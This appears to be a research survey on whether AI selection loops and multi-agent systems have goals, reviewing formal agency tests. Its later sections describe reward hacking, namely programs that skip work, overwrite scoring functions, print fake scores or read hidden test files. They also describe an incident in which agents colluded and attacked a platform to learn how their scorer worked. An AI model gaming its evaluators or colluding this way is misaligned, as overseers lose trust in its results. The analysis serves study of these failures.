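A system can be easy to describe in terms of goals without having any. Pettit's example is the bond market, which people describe as an agent although it isn't one. Suppose a bond pays 5 a year indefinitely and costs 100, so it yields 5%. The government announces a reckless budget, investors sell, and the price falls to 80. The yield is now 6.25%, and the government will pay about that rate on new loans. Each investor sold only to avoid a loss, but commentators may write that the market has punished the government.

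One reply is that markets do more than this. *Is the invisible hand an agent* points out that they resist control and adapt to suppression, and that outcomes people thought they had eliminated reappear in new forms. If a city caps rents, for example, landlords may charge heavily for furniture. This looks like the robustness in Flint's definition, but individual incentives explain it just as well, since every landlord has a reason to get around the cap. A market also has no counterpart to the court's voting rule or the loop's evaluator. Prices carry information between traders, but nothing in the market compares the overall result with a standard.

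The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler made a related argument about AI in general. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task. A program that recognizes faces is useful and in some sense intelligent, but it isn't an agent. A large enough collection of such services might do almost anything people ask for, from translation to the design of new computer chips, without any goal that runs through the whole. Inferring such a goal from the services' combined abilities would be the fallacy of composition again, this time starting from the abilities of the parts instead of their goals.

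Drexler's argument shows that a bundle of services need not be an agent, but it doesn't rule out that some are. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* accepts that advanced AI need not be agentic under this model but adds that there may be pressures toward agency. One likely pressure is that people who buy services want results and find it tedious to carry the output of one service to the next by hand.

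*Decomposing agency* divides agency into goals, the capacity to implement things, awareness of the situation, and planning, and observes that separate parts can supply each of these without being full agents. Management consultants, for instance, supply plans to firms that already have goals. In a selection loop, the evaluator holds the standard, the scaffold runs the programs, the archive records the current state, and the model proposes what to try next. These four parts would not form an agent if they were unconnected and a person decided what to do with each output, but in the loop they are connected, so every result affects the next attempt.

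### A script that calls its own model

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) is a story about how such a connection might arise by accident. Its main character has built a language model that is better than people at quick intuition but seems safe. The model has no wants, no memory between calls and no sense of itself as a particular thing in the world. Each call allows the equivalent of perhaps ten seconds of human thought.

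The user needs paperclips and asks for the best way to get a lot of them by tomorrow. The model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it answers with a short script, which works as follows:

1. It stores a piece of text, the prefix, that begins "This is part of a Shell script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow."
2. It sends the prefix to the model and asks for a list of ideas.
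3. For each idea, it sends the prefix again and asks for code that carries out the idea.
4. It runs whatever code comes back.

Veedrac explains this answer without attributing a hidden motive to the model. The model only had to recognize that models can turn ideas into code, and that a helpful assistant would know this. It made up the name of the command for calling it, because it has no information about how it is running.

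The user reads the script and doesn't run it. The story then considers what might have happened if the user had. The script might have crashed or placed a large number of orders. Or one of the calls to the model might have returned a suggestion to track the remaining time, because the pieces were poorly coordinated. To do this, a new program would have to recreate the script that launched it, with changes. More programs follow, spread to other computers and call the model in turn. Eventually one branch records results in a database on disk, becomes better organized than the others and shuts them down, keeping copies of their programs so that it can check later that it is preserving their intent.

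The prefix introduces the persistent goal. Before that, the request for paperclips existed only in the user's head and in one conversation, and the model would have switched to any other topic just as readily. The prefix copies the request into every later call, so each call starts with the same aim even though the model retains nothing between calls. An error in the printed script illustrates this. The script misspells the variable that holds the idea, so the prompt in step 3 would request code without specifying which idea to implement, but it would still include the goal.

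Veedrac considers this first script an agent already, because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. That seems too generous. The script goes through its list once and stops, whether or not its actions are producing paperclips, and it gets no feedback on which ideas worked, so it can't correct its course. Only the later programs, which monitor their own progress, can do that, and the database adds memory. By that point the story describes something much like an agent-led search with an archive, except that nobody designed it.

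Veedrac draws the broader conclusion that the danger comes from optimality, and that agents are only the means by which it takes effect, like the teeth of a tiger. No part of the system had the goal of creating a swarm of programs. Training made the model good at answering questions in general, and a self-improving agent is a very good answer to the question of how to get a lot of paperclips.

One commenter complained that this is too abstract to criticize properly and reads more like a story than an argument. The commenter also thought it misleading to suggest that a system could finish planning first and become an agent only when it carries out its plans, because real tasks require thought throughout. Veedrac replied that the programs in the story do produce their actions step by step, but that being able to think of a good next action is still different from being the agent that takes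 it.

The complaint has some force because "optimality" in the metaphor sometimes refers to the training that made the model capable, sometimes to the quality of a single answer, and sometimes to the search that the programs carry out later. Optimization power requires a ranking of outcomes and a space of possible ones, and the story specifies neither for the model's answer. Another commenter noted that a highly optimized output can be harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, which is only a number on paper. Veedrac answered that this output is safe because the domain allows so little. This is reasonable, but it makes the danger depend on what the system can affect, so optimality alone can't be the source of the danger. The criticism doesn't undermine the story's mechanism, since readers can follow how the goal passes from call to call without accepting the moral.

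### From an aggregate to a whole with a goal

These cases suggest four conditions that distinguish a whole with a goal from a mere aggregate. Some standard has to persist while the parts do their work. Results have to influence what the parts do next. The whole has to reach the same kind of outcome after a disturbance, which is part of what Pettit (2023) calls purposive flexibility. Finally, ascribing the goal to the whole has to explain something that the parts don't explain separately.

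| | Pedestrians | Bond market | Court | Veedrac's first script | Selection loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard persists | No | No | Yes, the voting rule | Yes, the prefix | Yes, the evaluator |
| Results influence the next step | Only for individuals | Yes, through prices | Yes, if the judges deliberate | No | Yes |
| The outcome survives disturbances | No | Often | Yes, for consistency | Hardly | Yes, within limits |
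| The whole explains more than the parts do separately | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the judges vote honestly | Hardly | Yes |

The selection loop meets all four conditions if its goal is a high score. It meets the third only within limits, as the run that stayed with fixed rows of circles for 437 generations shows. The fourth is the most open to dispute. Looking at any single part would not lead anyone to expect the loop to find the gaps in its evaluator. A critic can reply that we can explain this by the parts and their connections together, without mentioning a goal. That is true, but we can explain a brain's behavior in the same way.

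Pettit requires more of a group agent, including members who go along with the arrangement, a means of speaking for the group, and the ability to make commitments. The loop has none of these. It can pursue a score, but it can't promise someone a valid packing and take responsibility if the packing is bad.

The loop supports either the weak or the strong version, depending on whether the model has goals. If the model has none, the loop has a goal even though none of its parts do. If the model aims at dense packings, its goal still differs from the loop's, which is only a high score.

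## Formal tests for which part of a system is an agent

It is hard to judge consistently whether a goal explains a loop better than a description of its parts does. Several groups of researchers have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Before applying any of their tests, somebody has to decide what belongs to the system, which of its outputs count as actions, and what those actions could affect. For a composite system, these decisions can determine the answer.

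### Agents and devices

One approach is to describe the same behaviour in two ways and compare how well each description predicts it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, based such a comparison on Dennett's stances. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent by a goal from which one can work out the outputs. For an observer who starts with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

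$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

Each probability on the right is an average, over many possible goals for the agent and many possible rules for the device.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle picks each move from its last move and whatever is in the square ahead, which allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. As an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities, so the description with the lower figure predicts better:

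| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path the difference is 6.85, so the agent description is e<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 940, times as likely. The long detour still counts as an agent's path, because few simple reactions would have led to that balloon at all.

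On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device description scored 64.49 and the agent description 92.14, where lower is better. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals along the way, the agent description's score for the same path dropped to 30.30, better than the device's. The result therefore depends on which goals and reactions the observer thought to include.

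The result also depends on how long each description is. Orseau and colleagues regard a thermostat as a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple. The comparison in Sander's packing loop is borderline for the same reason. A coding agent's session is not borderline, because describing it as a device would mean including billions of apparently arbitrary weights.

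### Changing what an action does

This comparison uses only what a system actually did, so luck can distort the result. A stone that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue for an experimental test. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that maps the available information to an action. The stone would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

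Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only with probability *p* and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, this chance is 0.70, so right is the better choice. If the ice gets worse and *p* falls to 0.25, the chance is 0.30, and a mouse that knows about the ice should choose left. A mouse that switches to left passes this part of the test.

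A system counts as an agent only if it adapts for the sake of its action's effects. The experimenter can check this by cutting the connection between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. Changes to the ice should then no longer affect the mouse's policy. To identify the goal, the experimenter can instead cut the connection between the mouse's position and whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then ignores the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

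Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on such experiments recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals. The proof assumes that each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to a single agent, that agents respond optimally to every intervention and break ties in a fixed order, and that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. It also assumes that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. Optimal response is the least realistic of these assumptions for current AI systems. AgentGA's long-lived agent, which stopped too early, would violate it. With weaker assumptions, the algorithm still finds the decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

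A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. For the same reason, a reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the trained policy it produces generally isn't once frozen.

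### How well a goal predicts decisions

Both of these tests can be read as giving a yes or no, or at least a probability of one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a utility function *U* and asks how much better it predicts decisions than chance does:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi_{\beta}(D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

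Here π is the system's actual policy, the sum runs over its decisions *D*, and |*D*| is the number of options in each. The policy π<sub>β</sub> pursues *U* with competence β but is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses the β that best predicts the system's decisions, so a clumsy system can still count as somewhat goal-directed.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance that the mouse goes toward the cheese, and its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50% prediction. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

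Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues measured the best policy for goals of different sizes in a small grid with a cliff. Its MEG fell from 37.8 when the goal was a single square to 18.9 when it was four squares, because many more policies do well at the easier task. When the algorithm searched for a utility function itself, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

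A made-up case shows what the measure could do for a packing loop. Suppose the selection rule makes 100 choices between two programs and always keeps the one with the higher score. In 90 of them this is also the better valid packing, and in the other ten the higher score comes from overlaps that the evaluator missed. With respect to the score, the rule's MEG is 0.69 per choice. With respect to valid packings of equal importance, it is

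$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 + \ln 2 \approx 0.37$$

Without the ten exploits, both figures would be 0.69, and the measure couldn't tell the two goals apart.

MEG can be as high for a system that works against a goal as for one that pursues it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a policy a negative sign, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. In the next experiment, a high MEG for the sum of radii could therefore belong to a loop that searches for the worst packings.

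### Reversing the score of a packing loop

The causal test suggests a thought experiment in which someone multiplies the evaluator's score by −1, so that packings with a smaller sum of radii score higher. The new optimum is trivial, with all 26 circles at radius zero. Any part that pursues the score and can respond to the change should therefore adapt easily.

| What is inside the boundary | Next round | After a fresh run | Adapts for the sake of its effects? |
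|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen model call, same prompt | No change | No change | No |
| The archive | At most a few new programs | Programs for tiny circles | No |
| The whole loop | At most a few new programs | Tiny circles | Yes, for the score |
| An agent-led search | The agent may notice | Tiny circles, or a complaint about the evaluator | Depends on how it understands its task |
| The loop and its users | The users may notice | Dense packings, after a repair | Yes, for dense packings |

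The model call doesn't change because it ends before the evaluator runs. Including the model's training in the boundary makes no difference unless the model was trained on this score.

The answer is less clear if someone rewrites the prompt to explain the reversal. The model would then probably write a program for tiny circles. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can tell them in words that their actions now have different effects, and the same is true of a language model. But the definition also allows the reading that the model's policy is its fixed rule for turning prompts into programs, and that a new prompt only gives this rule a different input.

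The archive's failure is more surprising, since its contents change completely. But they would change even if the scaffold stopped showing old programs to the model, because the selection rule would still store whichever new programs scored highest. So the contents don't adapt for the sake of anything the archive affects. The selection rule doesn't adapt at all, since it always keeps the higher of two numbers.

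The whole loop behaves differently when an experimenter cuts the connection between its programs and their scores. If the evaluator gave every program the same score, nothing the loop wrote could affect that score, and reversing the score's sign would not change what the loop produced. The loop passes the test if we treat its final program as the decision and the score as the goal.

Timing can change this result. Suppose someone reverses the score halfway through a run, and the scaffold doesn't rescore its best program. That program keeps its old positive score while every new program gets zero or less, so nothing can replace it and the loop keeps its dense packing indefinitely. This happens because the stored score was never updated, but an observer might conclude that the loop cares about density. The causal test only works if the system can respond to the change, which here means starting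 a new run or rescoring the archive.

An agent-led search could respond within one session. AgentDiscover's agent predicts the score of each submission, so a negative score would stand out immediately. The agent might start shrinking the circles, or it might decide that the evaluator is broken and keep looking for dense packings because it was instructed to. The second response would show that the agent isn't pursuing the score, but it could still have another goal. To test for one, an experimenter would have to reverse the instructions and the evaluator separately, and then together.

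### Zooming in and out

Kenton and colleagues' analysis of actor-critic learning bears on whether a whole can have a goal that its parts lack. In this method, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The researchers modelled the actor's goal as getting a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal as making accurate estimates. A diagram with all these variables contains two agents, neither of which has reward as its goal. A coarser diagram, also accurate, includes only the action, the state of the world and the reward, and contains one agent, whose goal is reward.

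However, their test can't always tell how many agents there are. When a human and a robot share one utility function, the algorithm merges them into a single agent, because the example violates the assumption about connected groups. It would presumably also merge a team of AI agents that all work for the same score.

Leaving a step out of the diagram can also make a product count as a decision-maker. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and it gives correct readings or doesn't. The blueprint is the decision when the diagram includes all three steps, but if the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. A diagram that shows only an evolved program and its score would label the program as a decision for the same reason, since a different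 score would have led to a different program. This may be part of why it seems natural to write that an evolved program has a goal.

### The objection that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that no test can avoid such choices. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to reach them. The observer has to decide how to apply each condition. If a person uses a stick to feel the way, the boundary could include the stick or exclude it. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on the variables in the causal model. A rock always meets the goal of looking like a rock, so the observer needs a principle to exclude trivial goals. A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive by one standard and unchanging by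 another, which is the difficulty with the rewritten prompt.

Abel and colleagues call these four commitments a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and it leaves open how to choose a frame. They describe the choice as arbitrary, but their examples show only that several frames are plausible. Some may still be better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as a possible criterion. A train's speed also depends on a reference frame, but people on the train and on the platform can agree on its speed in each frame. Similarly, observers who disagree about the best boundary for a packing system can agree that a frozen model call with an unchanged prompt won't respond to a reversed score.

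*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes more specific objections to MEG. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes, moving at random reaches it as well as any plan would. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that MEG is zero for any utility that a system can't affect, which deals with most such cases, but the paper objects that whether the mouse "affects" its fate depends on how the model is written. If there is a second mouse, and each one's best move depends on what the other will do, the calculation has to include each one's beliefs about the other and quickly becomes too large to carry out. The same problem arises for teams of agents.

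The paper casts equal doubt on looking for goals inside a system. Its experiment trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. The paper infers that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, though it acknowledges that the choice of classifier might explain the result. The experiment is also a fairly narrow test, since sorting points into two classes is barely a goal, and raw weights may be a poor place to look for one.

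The paper disagrees with MacDermott and colleagues less than its title suggests. They describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goals that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that low evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals. They also acknowledge that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would be pointless. The paper accepts that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. It favors observing agents in realistic simulations, but those also require someone to decide what to simulate.

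### Behaviour and internal representations

Researchers can rely less on behaviour by also examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did both with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model saw a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with six wall densities. There were ten grids for each combination of size and density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

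The model chose the best move less often on larger grids and on those with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This counts against the possibility that the model had only learned habits such as moving up and to the right.

The model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another layout, with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key present and 75.5% without it. The goal of reaching the square predicts most of what the model did, but not its tendency to pick up useless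 keys, which may come from the many texts in which keys are worth having.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a particular fact from the model's activations. The probes recovered a map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This helps distinguish a model that misjudges the layout from one that isn't pursuing the goal, because a move can be wrong on the real grid but sensible on the model's own map. The activations held more information about the layout and later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

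These results answer part of the scepticism about internal goals, since the probes found relevant information in activations, whereas the earlier experiment had found none in weights. But a model can encode a goal's location without aiming to reach it, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The prompt also assigned the goal, so the study provides little evidence about goals that a model might have independently of its prompt.

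*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) addresses that question more directly and reports a gap between language models' preferences and their behaviour. The gap was consistent across a range of recent models, but the researchers did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost. They also caution that preference-seeking could appear in other settings. If the gap is real, a model may rank dense packings above loose ones when asked, yet not work any harder to get them.

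### Agents made of subagents

The tests so far apply to a system that somebody has already divided into variables. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when several agents can combine into one. They represent an agent as a probability distribution that gives every outcome in a finite set a positive probability. They assume that the agent favours the outcomes it gives high probability, and define its welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of that probability. This definition reflects how language models are trained, but it makes the large assumption that predicting an outcome is a way of wanting it.

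The agents combine by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their probabilities after raising each to a power:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights β<sub>i</sub> sum to one, and *Z* makes the probabilities do so too. Agent *i* gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i] > \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

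Suppose two agents both give outcome C a probability of 90%. One gives 8% to A and 2% to B, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the pooled distribution gives C about 91.8% and A and B about 4.1% each. Each agent's expected welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the pool moves probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favour. Averaging the two distributions instead would leave C at 90% and lower both agents' welfare to −0.417.

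Lee and colleagues prove that this difference is general. Under averaging, no group can make one member better off without making another worse off. The same is true under logarithmic pooling for two agents with different beliefs when there are only two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling allows groups of any size in which everyone gains, but some sets of agents are so incompatible that at least one loses whatever the weights.

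Another theorem shows that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, even if the subagents pool exactly to the original agent. Similarly, a company can gain from a merger that leaves one of its departments worse off.

They also prove that any agent of this kind can be split into any number of distinct subagents. For two subagents with equal weights, one can be proportional to *P* × *f* and the other to *P* / *f*, where *f* is any positive function that isn't constant. The *f* cancels when they combine, leaving *P*. Since *f* could be almost anything, the existence of such a split is no evidence that a model really contains those subagents.

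The paper applies its framework to the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to be helpful seems to make a hostile persona easier to bring out. If a helpful persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, the weights of other personas must change to compensate. Lee and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much weight opposed personas must gain. Their simplest case has a single opposed persona, and no other persona loses weight. This case can't arise with so small a change in behaviour, because the weights must sum to one and the opposed persona would therefore have to lose weight. The general inequality still holds, but personas that resemble the helpful one could also compensate by losing weight.

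Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found such personas in any particular model, and they treat the names as labels for directions in a probability distribution. The parts of a packing loop, by contrast, are in separate files, so nobody has to infer them. But the theorems don't cover the loop, because the model writes a program and the evaluator scores it, and the two don't pool probabilities.

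## What cheating and team failures show about where goals sit

Cheating can show whether a loop pursues good packings or only a high score, which successes alone can't. If a system does something that its evaluator rewards but its designers didn't want, we learn that it was following the evaluator. Team failures provide another kind of evidence. When several agents fail at a task that a single agent with the same model does well, the model alone can't explain the failure.

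### Exploits that selection preserves

Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, in which the system exploited loopholes in mathematical checks and unreliable answers from cheap language models. Some searches also drifted toward trivial solutions, and the researchers had to design evaluators that excluded them.

Mathematicians outside the development team had the same trouble. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 of them through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and found that cheating was a frequent failure. One program created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. An AI critic checked setups for known loopholes before a run and caught common ones, but others still appeared as the programs evolved.

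Selection can produce cheating even when no part of the system wants to cheat. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as exploring constructions while fixed test code defines success. If that code is slightly wrong, selection favours programs that score well because of the error just as it favours those that get the mathematics right. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising cases from the work of more than 100 researchers and likewise concludes that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and exploits.

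Oved and colleagues found an extreme example when they compared three search strategies. One of their tasks was to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions each so that they finish as soon as possible. The score depends on the makespan, the total time that the schedules take:

$$\text{score} = \frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}$$

The evaluator checked that a schedule ordered its transactions validly, but not that it included every transaction in the workload. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. The resulting makespan was 46, so the program scored 10<sup>6</sup>/47, or 21,277, about four times any earlier result.

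| Strategy | Transactions that its best program scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | About 255 of 300 | About 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

Only one strategy's best program did the whole job, and that strategy ranked last. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced a one-transaction scheduler, so a single run would have had a 5% chance of producing one, and three runs about a 15% chance of producing at least one.

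Selection could produce such a program by accident. Suppose one program in 4,000 leaves out some transactions because of an ordinary bug, such as a loop that stops early. Someone who asks the model for a single program will almost never see this bug. But 40 runs of 200 rounds produce 8,000 programs, which have an 86% chance of including it at least once. The bug shortens the schedule, so the program scores well and the scaffold gives it to the model as an example to improve. Edits that leave out more transactions score higher still. The search can end up with a program that skips 99 transactions even if the model only ever edited the code it was given.

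*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), which describes the Vesper system, warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Vesper therefore has a separate agent read each program that passes evaluation, and the scaffold stops using suspected cheats as parents.

### Evidence that a proposer intended an exploit

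Oved and colleagues report what the programs did but not how the model reasoned. Their one-transaction scheduler could be an accident that selection preserved or a deliberate cheat, and it would get the same score either way.

The model's reasoning before it wrote the program would help decide this. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) has a judge score such reasoning from 0 to 5 on several scales. One measures whether the model predicts what the evaluator will accept, and another whether it identifies a workable way to exploit the evaluator. The judge may use only what the model expresses or clearly implies, not what is visible only in the finished program. A model that wrote "the validator never counts the transactions, so I can drop most of them" would score high on both scales, while one that wrote about returning a partial schedule to save time would not.

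A model can understand an evaluator without intending to exploit it. In the paper's experiments, instruction training seemed to improve models' understanding of the evaluator, while safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it. Reasoning that never mentions the evaluator is weak evidence that a model isn't exploiting it, since the model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

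Another test is to close the loophole. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends reporting whether the behaviour then persists and whether the model had a chance to inspect the scoring code. If the scheduler was a preserved accident, adding a check that counts transactions should stop the cheating. If the proposer has the goal of scoring high by any means, it should start looking for another loophole. A researcher could also tell the model in some calls that the check is missing and in others that it works, which is a small version of the causal tests in the previous section.

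Comparing models on the same tasks can show whether the tendency to cheat is in the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling that had further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* gives exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. Both models had the same evaluator, so the evaluator can't explain the difference. But the comparison covers a single family of models, and the survey calls it only suggestive. A higher rate shows a disposition to exploit gaps, which need not involve a plan.

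### When the searching model can notice the gap

In AgentDiscover, a coding agent directs the search and can run its own experiments, so it is much more likely to notice a gap in the scoring. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found several such gaps when they adapted evaluators from earlier work.

Some evaluators didn't check that the output was a solution. In a signal-processing task, a candidate that returned only two samples scored 0.9259, while the best score after the correction was 0.7948. Another task was to reorder a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. One candidate discarded the table, returned a single long row repeatedly, and scored 0.994, while the best legitimate reordering scored 0.737.

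Other evaluators ran the candidate in the same process that computed the score. One candidate replaced the function that measures correlation with one that always returned a billion, and received a score of 200 million. Another printed a score of a billion and exited, and the evaluator reported that number.

A load-balancing task is more informative about the agent. A program had to prepare for the next workload without seeing it, and the researchers credit the agent itself with finding two ways to see it:

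1. The agent couldn't open the file of workloads, but the programs it submitted could. Programs that read the file raised a balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. A list of forbidden keywords didn't prevent this, because a program can assemble a file's location from pieces.
2. The evaluator returned whatever a program printed and replayed the same workloads every time. Some programs printed the workloads, and later ones stored the answers. This raised the task's overall score from 0.153 to 0.201.

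Printing the workloads doesn't raise the score by itself, so a loop that selects only on score wouldn't favor a program that prints them and would find the second exploit only by luck. An agent with a memory can print the workloads in one submission to use them in the next. But programmers often print inputs when debugging, so the agent may have seen the opportunity only afterwards. The agent's score predictions before each submission could help settle this. An unusually high prediction for the first program with stored answers would suggest that the agent knew what they were for. The audit doesn't include this analysis.

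Unlike FunSearch's model, the agent could also notice the gap and leave it alone. Its instructions describe the problem and set a score to beat, and an exploit satisfies only the second instruction. How the agent responds to a gap is therefore evidence about which instruction it gives more weight, whereas an exploit in FunSearch is mainly evidence about the evaluator.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues now run candidates separately from the scorer, give them only public data and withhold their printed output. These measures work whether or not the agent meant to cheat, so their success doesn't reveal its motive. In the signal-processing task, the metric still rewards smoothness so strongly that the exact answer scores only 0.727. The researchers left the metric unchanged to keep their results comparable with earlier work, and all five methods they compared scored above the exact answer.

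A much larger incident provides better evidence of motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security test on which they were supposed to work separately. It also found that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, although a scorer that grades each agent separately gives them no reason to do so.

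### Teams that lose a goal their members share

The agents in that incident cooperated on something nobody had asked for, but teams can also fail to do something that every member would have done alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

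One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs \$4,000 and discharge \$500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below \$1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the first goal requires treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost is then

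$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445 \text{ dollars}$$

The budget allowed only 14 treatments, enough for half of the cases, so every program had to partly sacrifice one goal. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

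Srinivasan and colleagues offer diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to somebody else, as an explanation, rather than the teams caring more about money. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, an agent discovered the problem in only 27% of the ordinary team runs, so most teams didn't know about the missed patients and didn't weigh them against the budget. Agents who did see the harm were also less likely to act on it.

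The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team these three behaviours account for:

| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught | Part that testing, discovery and fixing account for |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 points | 62% |
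| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |

The 84% is the drop in the single agent's advantage, from 24.1 to 3.9 points, after accounting for the three behaviours. It is not a causal estimate, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed who tested and fixed things.

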